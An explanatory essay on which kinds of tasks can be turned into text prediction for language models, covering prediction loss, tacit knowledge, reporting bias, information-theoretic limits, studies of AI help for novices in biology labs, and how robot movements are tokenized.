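# Which kinds of tasks resist being cast as text prediction, and why that matters for forecasts

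## What it takes to turn a task into text prediction

A large language model, the kind of program at the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Developers train it on a very large body of recorded text, repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to whatever actually came next. This text prediction improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, so forecasters can extend that trend and ask when a future model will do a lawyer's or a plumber's job.

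Some work, such as translating, sitting exams and programming, is easy to turn into text prediction because people already do it in writing. Other work is harder to convert because nobody wrote the know-how down, a mistake does its damage in half a second, the result takes five years to come in, or experts can't agree on whether the result was any good. A forecast based on text prediction may therefore be accurate about translators but badly wrong about plumbers, and the size of the error depends on what it takes to convert the task into text.

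### Tokens and prediction loss

A model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or some other coded symbol. OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It represents common strings as single tokens and builds rare ones from smaller pieces, down to single bytes, so it can take in any text.

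At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The penalty at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the penalty as a storage cost: with logarithms to base 2, it is the smallest number of bits in which anyone who has the same model could record that token. The average penalty over all T tokens of a text is the prediction loss:

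loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

Take the sentence "The kettle is hot." and suppose that a model splits it into five tokens and gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| hot | 1/8 | 3 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The penalties add up to 20 bits, so the loss is 4 bits per token, or about 2.8 nats in natural logarithms. A loss of 4 bits means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2⁴ = 16 equally likely options, a number called the perplexity. If more training raises the probability of "hot" from 1/8 to 1/2, that token's penalty falls from 3 bits to 1, and the loss falls to 3.6 bits per token. To improve this prediction, the model had to learn something about kettles. Improving its predictions on a page of chemistry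 would have required learning some chemistry, which is the main reason to expect text prediction to produce general ability.

In real models, small changes in loss go with large changes in what the model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the company's figures as log perplexity, which is the same quantity as prediction loss. The list in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, point out that OpenAI measured these losses on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Code is repetitive, which helps explain why the losses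 are so far below those in the kettle example.

### Tasks as prompts

A model that predicts documents is useful for a task only if someone arranges the task so that the answer is the natural continuation of the text. Researchers worked out how to do this in 2018 and 2019.

McCann, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce rewrote ten language tasks as triples of question, context and answer in *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018), and trained one network on all of them. For translation, the question asked for the German version, the context held the English sentence and the answer was the German one. The tasks included programming, in the form of database queries. The question asked for a translation from English into SQL (the database query language), the context gave the table's column names, and the answer was the query. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues reduced the format to plain text in and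 plain text out in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Given "translate English to German: That is good.", their model learned to produce "Das ist gut." Classification also fit this format. Given two statements, the model wrote the word "entailment" if one implied the other.

Both groups still relied on thousands of labelled examples per task. Radford and colleagues asked whether a model needed the labels, since people have already done many such tasks in passing on the web. In one page from their data, somebody complains about the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum", so a model that predicts the end of that sentence well is translating. They also argued more formally that the loss on a labelled task is the ordinary prediction loss counted over the answer tokens only, so a model that reached the lowest possible loss on all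 the text would reach it on the answers too. Whether training gets close to that point is an empirical question, and in their early experiments models learned much more slowly this way than from labels.

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents and then tested it with prompts alone. For translation, they showed it a few pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. Removing that hint lowered the summary score by 6.4 points, so it did prompt GPT-2 to summarize. The results were still poor. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French and 11.5 from French to English, where the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, and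 its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. But the researchers had filtered non-English pages out of the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, so it was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all.

The remaining gains came from larger models trained the same way, with further training added. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the ceiling is roughly 93%.

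Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind took the idea beyond language in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained a single network, Gato, to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. To do this they had to serialize all the data, that is, write it as one sequence of tokens. Text became integers from 0 to 31,999, and a button press became an integer below 1,024. They compressed continuous values, such as the torque at a robot's joint, into the range from −1 to 1 and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, each with its own integer. They split images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The sequence followed time order, with each observation followed by a separator, an action and then the next observation. When running, Gato produced the tokens of one action, a program converted them into a button press or an arm movement, and the resulting observation was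 added to the end of the sequence.

Gato was trained with the loss from the kettle example, masked so that only text and recorded actions counted. It therefore learned what an expert had done in each situation, but not how the situation would change as a result. *RoboCat* (2023) reports that a later DeepMind system performed better when it also had to predict camera images five steps ahead.

Gato scored more than half of the expert's result on over 450 of its 604 control tasks and matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. This showed that a very wide range of tasks can be written as token sequences. It was weaker evidence about learning, because most of the control recordings came from specialist programs that had already mastered each environment, and those specialists still outperformed Gato on Atari.

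### Four conditions

So a task can go into tokens and still come out badly. For training on recorded data to produce a good performer, the task has to meet four conditions:

1. Its inputs and outputs fit into symbols, fast enough for the work.
2. A large record of good performance exists.
3. Training covers the consequences of the model's own actions.
4. Somebody, or some program, can check success soon and reliably.

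Catching a glass that slides off a table fails as text prediction because there is too little time. The glass reaches the floor in about four tenths of a second, and before then the system has to turn camera images into tokens, run the model and turn the output into arm movements, several times over. Reed and colleagues faced the same problem with a less demanding task, stacking blocks. Their robot worked at 20 steps a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per step. They limited their model, Gato, to 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), fewer than GPT-2's 1.5 billion, so that it could control a robot in real time, and the smaller size made it less capable.

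Kneading bread dough until it is ready doesn't work as text prediction because there is too little record of how bakers know when to stop. Recipes and videos are plentiful, but they describe the end point in a couple of words, such as "smooth and elastic." Bakers judge it by how the dough pushes back against the palm. This is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words, and nobody has recorded much of it in any other form either.

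Reversing a car and trailer into a driveway poses a different problem, because even abundant recordings of skilled drivers may not be enough. Skilled drivers keep the trailer nearly straight. If a model that copies them makes a small steering error, the trailer can swing to an angle that appears in no recording, so the model has no example of how to correct it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a copier that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert met can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With one error per thousand steps and a manoeuvre of a hundred steps, that is 10 mistakes in the worst case, compared with 0.1 if errors had no knock-on effect. The paper's remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and train again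 on the enlarged record. Text generation has the same problem, because each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. The prediction loss doesn't measure this, because it is always computed with the true preceding text.

Advising a friend on whether to take a job is hard to cast as text prediction because good advice is hard to identify. The evidence comes in over years, luck affects the outcome, and nobody sees how the other choice would have gone. Text prediction has an instant check on every token, but that check only measures resemblance to the record, which contains both good and bad advice, so someone has to sort it. Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score, which was easy because the environments compute a score. Radford and colleagues used a much rougher filter, keeping pages that Reddit users had linked to and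 upvoted. Career advice has no filter as good as either.

These four conditions are matters of degree, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. Many of Gato's environments had no large record of expert play until specialist programs generated one, which they could do only because every attempt was scored. The last condition, quick checking, matters more than the other three because it can be used to produce a record, and it is harder to get a quick check from a record.

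### What reinforcement learning adds

GPT-2 learned only from text. The models of 2025 and 2026 also take images as input, call tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and go through two broad stages of training. The first, pretraining, is still mostly prediction on a very large body of recorded data. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program changes the model to score higher. In this stage models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

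How much each stage contributes is in dispute. Pachocki thinks the other methods are mostly ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from the predictor. Some of Kaplan's figures, tabulated in oaoage's Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026), suggest otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a composite index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. OpenAI had put o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, through far more reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. However, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text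 into tokens, along the way, which can shift the numbers.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve without getting better at text prediction. Across 19 of these models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier did, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading labs' closed models. Still, text prediction is plainly no longer all of modern training, though it remains the core.

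The four conditions still apply with reinforcement learning, but their relative importance changes. It lets a model learn from the consequences of its own actions, which can make up for a missing record, but it still requires a score. Tasks with few records have therefore become much more tractable since 2019 if their results are quick to check, and have gained a good deal less if checking is slow.

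### Where the conditions hold

If this account is right, AI should by now do well on tasks that meet all four conditions, and it largely does. The old recipe for a reasoning benchmark was a text-only task with easily graded output that human experts could do within several hours and do better than AI. According to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, that recipe no longer yields a hard test. The essay's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted about two years before models saturated it. Epoch AI's criteria differ from the four conditions but overlap with them, since text-only tasks are easy to encode and short, gradable ones are easy to check.

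Length by itself seems to matter less than one might think. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, a model gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and must write a program that behaves identically. Models have rebuilt a program originally written in about 16,000 lines of C. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he calls the guess extremely speculative. When he described the results, models could not yet rebuild the hardest programs, which have around 100,000 lines. The specification is so exact that a model can test its progress at every step. A task that might take an engineer weeks therefore contains thousands of quick checks.

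People build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade, so saturated benchmarks are evidence about gradable tasks and little else. Models also still fail at some gradable tasks. The same essay notes that GPT-5.5 Pro kept getting one grade-school arithmetic problem wrong, and that some models advised walking to the car wash to have the car cleaned.

Epoch AI suggests creating new benchmarks by giving up one usual feature at a time, and its own example gives up "text-only". At a staff retreat, the team ordered IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, gave several models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%, while people seem to finish in well under half an hour, based on the team's light testing. The task only required reading pictures, and it was short and easy to grade. The most likely difficulty is encoding, because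 a model has to turn line drawings of near-identical parts into symbols without losing the small differences in shape that tell them apart. One informal test can't rule out that the scores are equally due to how few such puzzles have been recorded. Epoch AI also describes AI's visual reasoning as growing rapidly from a lower base, so the 40% has probably gone up since May.

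## Skills that people cannot put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge, such as the baker's feel for dough, goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In 1966 he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a face they know from a crowd of thousands, yet usually can't explain how.

Polanyi traced the difficulty to attention. People can describe what they are attending to, but they struggle to describe what they rely on to attend to it. A baker attends to the dough by relying on sensations in the palm, and loses track of the dough when concentrating on the palm instead. If Polanyi is right, neither a longer interview with the baker nor more recipes will produce a much better description.

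### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is know-how that somebody could describe but doesn't, perhaps to keep a secret or because they don't realize the listener needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there. Collins's examples are the rules of language and the ability to ride a bicycle through traffic, which takes a sense of what other road users expect.

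In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins adds that relational, somatic and collective knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. He thinks people could in principle spell out the first two, but that collective knowledge will resist this "as far as we can foresee". In a bakery, for instance, he thinks machines could take over much of the master baker's work but could not judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

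*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain. A laser is a good test case because it either works or it doesn't. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

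Several people Collins spoke to had tried to get a laser working from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, often more than once, or had taken on a staff member from one.

Part of the reason is that people held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done something and never enough for anyone else to do it. But the builders themselves often didn't know what mattered. One laboratory shared the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that followed this advice found the machining impossible. Yet a British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one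 used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Looking back, Collins says that a lot of what the laser builders had to learn was relational. This makes the laser study weaker evidence of a permanent barrier than it seems, because relational knowledge tends to get into print eventually. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a slower case. Russian physicists had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and Western laboratories did not repeat the measurement until 1999, twenty years later. According to an editorial in *Nature*, one obstacle was the grease on a thread in the apparatus. The Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The trick has now been published in a journal,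 so language models can learn it from text.

### What writers leave out

Writers also omit things that everybody already knows. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses word counts from about a trillion words of web text, in which "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely as an aeroplane to crash per mile travelled, but the web text had more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme also ran a program that extracted general facts from text, and it found almost a million statements implying that a person may have eyes but fewer than 1,600 implying that a person may have a spleen.

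People try to tell each other things that are new and interesting, so how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. This is called reporting bias. Some facts, such as that you can't grab something out of reach, go almost entirely unsaid because children learn them through physical experience before they can talk.

Still, people reveal obvious facts indirectly when they write. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Gordon and Van Durme suggested searching for such sentences. A model trained to predict text picks up the same clues without anyone pointing them out, because they help it predict the next word. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that early language models judged common but unmentioned events better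 for this reason, but overestimated very rare events even more than their training text did.

Local knowledge doesn't get into text the way common knowledge does. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) describes a visit to a chemical company that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The company had less control over the plant than it had expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems as they walked around, from a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil, and they couldn't smell anything in the control room. Thousands of sentences take it for granted that dropped glasses break, because everybody knows it, but perhaps a dozen people know how one particular pump sounds before it fails, and none of them has a reason to write about it.

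Shaw sees the same gap in software, which is about as well recorded as any work. In several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture, researchers used AI to work out the design of programs from their code. The AI mostly recovered the modules and their dependencies, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that led the designers to that structure.

Reporting bias is a smaller obstacle for language models than one might have guessed in 2013, at least for facts that everyone knows. Know-how that belongs to one plant or project is a bigger obstacle, and training a larger model on the same public text won't remove it.

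### What prediction can recover, and where it stops

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the usual argument for expecting a text predictor to learn things the text doesn't state in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever argued that a model has to understand the reality that produced the text to predict the next token well. People write what they write because of their thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things, so a good enough predictor would have to work those out too.

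A till receipt, for example, lists items and their prices, followed by the total. If a model treats every total from £0.00 to £99.99 as equally likely, there are 10,000 possibilities, and its loss on the total is about 13.3 bits. A model that has learned to add has almost no loss there. Receipts don't explain addition, but training to lower the prediction loss favours a model that can add, because the totals come from adding the prices.

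A model trained to predict text only has to learn about a cause as far as it affects the text. For example, a cashier's humming doesn't change the digits on a receipt, so a model can't learn the tune by training on receipts.

Information theory has an exact version of this limit. Write S for a skill, T for the text that skilled people have produced, and M for the trained model. If the model learns about the skill only through the text, the three form a chain:

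S → T → M

The mutual information I(S; T) is the number of bits by which reading T reduces one's uncertainty about S. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that in any such chain

I(S; M) ≤ I(S; T)

In words, the model can't hold more information about the skill than the text does. The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what T and M together reveal about S, and they must agree:

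I(S; T) + I(S; M | T) = I(S; M) + I(S; T | M)

I(S; M | T) is the information about the skill that the model would add for someone who already had all of the text. It equals zero because everything the model has about the skill came from that text. The last term, I(S; T | M), can't be negative, so I(S; M) can't exceed I(S; T). More parameters or longer training can bring the model closer to this limit but can't raise it.

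Suppose the force a practised cook uses to hold a raw egg falls into one of 16 bands, all equally likely to a reader who knows nothing about it. That reader starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. If books describe grip with only four words ("gently", "lightly", "firmly" and "hard"), and each word covers four bands, then reading "gently" gives the reader 2 bits of information and leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. A model trained only on those books can only guess among the four remaining bands, so it will be wrong three times out of four, however many parameters it has.

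### Ways around the limit

Nobody disputes the theorem. Its weakness as an argument about AI is that nobody can measure I(S; T) for all recorded text, and the true value may be much higher than one would guess from the cookbooks.

A model that has read physics as well as cookbooks can work out how hard to grip an egg. An egg weighs about 60 grams, so gravity pulls on it with about 0.6 newtons. If two fingertips hold it from the sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.6 newtons or the egg slips. The shell can usually withstand a few tens of newtons, so a grip of 2 or 3 newtons is safe, although no cookbook gives the force. This derivation is consistent with the inequality because T already included the physics books.

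Raspberries are hard to pick because the force needed to hold one is only slightly less than the force that bruises it. Both forces vary with the ripeness of the individual berry, so nobody can write down the right grip in advance, and human pickers don't know it until their fingers close on the fruit. They adjust their grip according to what their fingertips feel, following a rule they learned through practice and can't state. A touch sensor can measure the berry, but it doesn't supply that rule.

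The rule could come from experiment. If a machine squeezes a few thousand berries and records the results, E, the model has a second source of information. The ceiling becomes I(S; T, E), the information in the text and the experiments together, which can be far higher than the information in the text alone. The machine may not need the human skill at all. It could use a soft gripper that can't bruise anything, much as the American laser builders used banister rail instead of learning to machine electrodes. How much practice a robot needs is a separate and mostly empirical question.

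A model can also learn what people know by asking them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) describes an agent that documents a company's data table by questioning employees one at a time, judging the gaps in its own description and following up suggestions about whom to ask next. In 864 simulated companies it recovered 94.9% of the full knowledge, and it could do so without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start. However, the employees were also language models, and what they knew was a set of facts about the table's columns, which is the easiest kind of relational knowledge. Real employees forget, keep information to themselves and aren't always aware of what they know, and an interviewer can't get a description from someone who is unable to put their skill into words.

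Experts' recorded behaviour shows what they know even when they can't put it into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier researchers had collected 700 typed exchanges in which a child made a mistake and a novice tutor replied, and had asked expert tutors how they would have replied. They had also interviewed four experts and turned their answers into a three-step decision procedure. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, with both sets of replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps.

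Researchers then recruited 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave most of them one of several versions of the guidance, and had everyone reply to new student mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those given the procedure from the interviews scored 0.43 below, and those given the steps GPT-4o wrote from the recorded exchanges scored 0.09 above, effectively a tie. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges helped no more than the interview procedure did, so the additional gain came from the recorded behaviour.

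The paper's title overstates this result. Nearly all of the advantage over the interview procedure was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was well within chance. GPT-4o's list included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies from the group given that list opened with something like "Good try". A language model also scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample agreed with its scores fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54), and nobody measured whether any child learned more. Still, a model found something in the experts' replies that they had left out of their interviews, an omission Polanyi would have predicted.

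Knowing how to tell a nine-year-old that an answer is wrong without putting them off arithmetic is close to what Collins calls collective knowledge, the kind he expected machines to take longest to acquire. Models have also learned his own example, the rules of language. Nobody has managed to write all of those rules down, so Collins may still be right that people can't spell them out. But a model can learn them from enough examples of people following them, and for language it has had trillions of words. For models trained on text, then, the order of difficulty is nearly the reverse of his. They learned how people talk to each other early on, while somatic knowledge, which Collins thought people could in principle spell out, is harder for them because very little of it appears in text.

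### Novices at the laboratory bench

Laboratory work is a good place to look for the difference because it includes both desk work and work done by hand. Researchers have studied it closely because they worry that chatbots could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills.

Models do very well on biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. METR (2026), in a post by one of the researchers behind the trial described below, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

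Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on laboratory skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks both groups worked through a set of laboratory tasks without a teacher. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

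Only 4 of 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, with no real difference between the groups. Models may have helped with one of the three tasks, growing cells. In that task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner.

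Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only nine participants finished, too few for the trial to detect a moderate benefit. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models tested are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably help more. Still, the trial shows that beginners did not get results close to an expert's, even with models that beat most experts on written questions.

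Some of the missing skill was not tacit. The models often gave wrong answers on a planning step that involved no handwork. And more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on clean technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, both of which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. Novices with and without AI rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video of someone's hands records details that a written procedure leaves out, so some of the skill that seems impossible to record may already be recorded, but in a form that the chatbots of 2025 weren't good at passing on.

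OpenAI has tried an arrangement in which the model doesn't need the manual skill. With Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, it had GPT-5 try to make a laboratory procedure more efficient. GPT-5 proposed changes, received the results of real experiments, and revised its proposals over several rounds, introducing a novel mechanism along the way. It didn't need an explanation of how to hold a pipette, only a measurable result from each round. Reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of quick check.

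Arrangements like this call for two separate forecasts, which people tend to treat as one. When AI will greatly speed up laboratory research depends mostly on how good the model's proposals are and how fast people can test them, and tacit knowledge hardly delays it. When a laboratory will be able to run without skilled people depends on machines acquiring the manual skill, and progress in text prediction is weak evidence about that.

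## Why physical control is hard to learn from recordings

Much of the manual skill that a laboratory robot lacks consists of small corrections during the work. Pushing a network plug into its socket takes a person a second or two. They line it up by eye, and when it catches on the rim, they feel which way it is off and shift it until it slides in. Engineers call this closed-loop control, which means that each action depends on the result of the last one. Under open-loop control, a machine plays back a fixed movement without checking the result. That works in a factory that clamps every socket in the same place, but it fails if the socket sits two millimetres to the left.

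Robots are usually taught physical tasks by imitation learning, also called behavior cloning. An operator steers the robot's arms through the task a few hundred times by remote control while a computer records the camera images and movements, and a model then learns to copy the operator. To treat this as text prediction, engineers have to turn the movements into tokens, and each step of the conversion loses some precision or speed.

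### From movement to tokens

The computer first samples the movement, recording at fixed intervals the position of each joint or hand and how far the gripper has closed. The recordings used in *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) range from 5 samples a second for a single arm to 50 a second for a two-armed robot folding shirts. With 14 numbers per sample, the shirt-folding robot produces 700 numbers a second. A slow rate misses whatever happens between samples, so at 5 a second a plug can hit the socket's rim and slip off without leaving a trace.

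Each number then has to become a token. *RT-2* (2023) describes an early vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers at Google DeepMind cut every coordinate into equal bins, as in Gato, but used 256 instead of 1,024. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example of a movement in this form. In one version of RT-2, the developers reassigned the 256 least used tokens of an existing model to represent actions, and let the model choose only among those during robot tasks.

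If a coordinate covers one metre, each of the 256 bins is 3.9 millimetres wide, and rounding can put the hand almost 2 millimetres off. A network plug has well under a millimetre of play. RT-2 recorded the change in position at each step instead of the position itself. Changes cover a smaller range, so the bins are finer, but the rounding errors can add up from step to step. Speed was a bigger limitation. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced only 1 to 3 actions a second, and a version with 5 billion produced about 5.

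A robot that samples and acts faster could react sooner, but faster sampling makes the prediction task too easy. Suppose the plug moves towards the socket at 5 centimetres a second and the computer samples its position 50 times a second. The plug advances 1 millimetre per sample, so with bins of 3.9 millimetres the token changes only about once in four samples. Without using the camera images, a model can give a probability of 3/4 to the same token again and 1/4 to the next one along. Its prediction loss is then about 0.8 bits per token, compared with 8 bits for guessing uniformly among 256 bins, but a robot that always carries out this model's most likely token never moves.

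Pertsch and colleagues trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points and varied only how finely they sampled the curve, from 25 to 800 steps. The error rose steeply with the number of steps, until the network just repeated its first value. On real robots, models trained on movements divided into simple bins made no progress at clearing a table when the movements were sampled 20 times a second, or at folding shirts when they were sampled 50 times a second.

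Their remedy, the FAST tokenizer, compresses the movement before the model sees it. It works on one second at a time:

1. It scales each coordinate so that nearly all values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It rewrites each coordinate's path as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, as the JPEG format does with images.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds to a whole number. Hands move smoothly, so most of the fast waves become zero.
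4. It merges numbers that often occur together into single tokens, much as language models do with letters.

The number of tokens needed to represent one second of shirt folding fell from 700 to 53. A single arm needed roughly 30 tokens a second across most sampling rates, which suggests that the token count now reflected the complexity of the movement.

Rounding keeps the broad sweep of the arm but drops any wave smaller than 0.05 on the scaled range. That hardly matters for carrying a shirt across a table, but it can remove the little wiggle that frees a plug from the rim. The model was also slow because it still had to produce its tokens one after another. It took about 750 milliseconds to plan a second of movement, compared with about 100 for a version that didn't use tokens. The delay did no harm on the tasks that Pertsch and colleagues tested, in which nothing moved by itself, but they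 doubted the model would be fast enough for highly dynamic tasks. Developers have since built tokenizers that learn their codes from data instead of using fixed waves, and *ActionPiece* (2026) describes several of them.

### Chunks of movement and continuous actions

FAST relies on the model predicting a whole stretch of movement at once, which researchers call an action chunk. Chunks let a slow model run a fast robot, but the robot carries out part of each chunk without responding to new observations. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (November 2026), from the robotics team of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a robot that takes 30 commands a second. The model outputs 50 commands at a time, enough for about 1.7 seconds, and aims to send a new chunk three times a second. The controller drops up to four commands that went out of date while the model was computing, then shifts gradually from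 the old chunk to the new one.

At those rates, about 36 commands of the old chunk are left when a new one arrives. The blending formula raises the new chunk's weight from zero to only about a quarter over the next ten commands, which take a third of a second. This keeps the arm from jerking, but when the plug catches on the rim, the robot mostly continues with its earlier plan for a while. Human fingers respond to a slipping object in about a tenth of a second. The robot's inputs are three camera views and the position of its own arms, with no measurement of force, so it has to detect the snag by sight.

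Most recent robot models avoid bins altogether and generate the movement as continuous numbers, usually by flow matching or a close relative called diffusion. In flow matching, the training program takes a recorded chunk a and a chunk of random noise z of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − s) × z + s × a

The network receives x, s, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to output the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, which is a − z. To produce a movement, it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in small steps, such as ten steps of one tenth each. It refines every number in the chunk at once, which is one reason it is faster than generating tokens one at a time. It can also handle recordings in which some operators approached the socket from the left and others from the right, whereas a network trained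 only to minimize the average error would tend to aim between the two.

The drawback is that training without action tokens is no longer text prediction. *BiCAT* (2026) explains that predicting discrete action tokens can be slower, but it trains the underlying model in the same way as pretraining did, and so preserves more of what the model learned from images and text. Pertsch and colleagues noticed a difference of this kind in one test, where the version trained without tokens often ignored its written instructions.

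Meituan's team uses both methods in turn. In the first stage, the team uses the ordinary next-token loss to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 15,060 hours of robot recordings, written as FAST tokens, and 147 million image-text samples. In the second stage, the team discards the action tokens because of their rounding error, attaches a new output network and trains it by flow matching. The robot still gets much of its knowledge of objects and instructions from text prediction, but the part that moves the arm is trained by flow matching.

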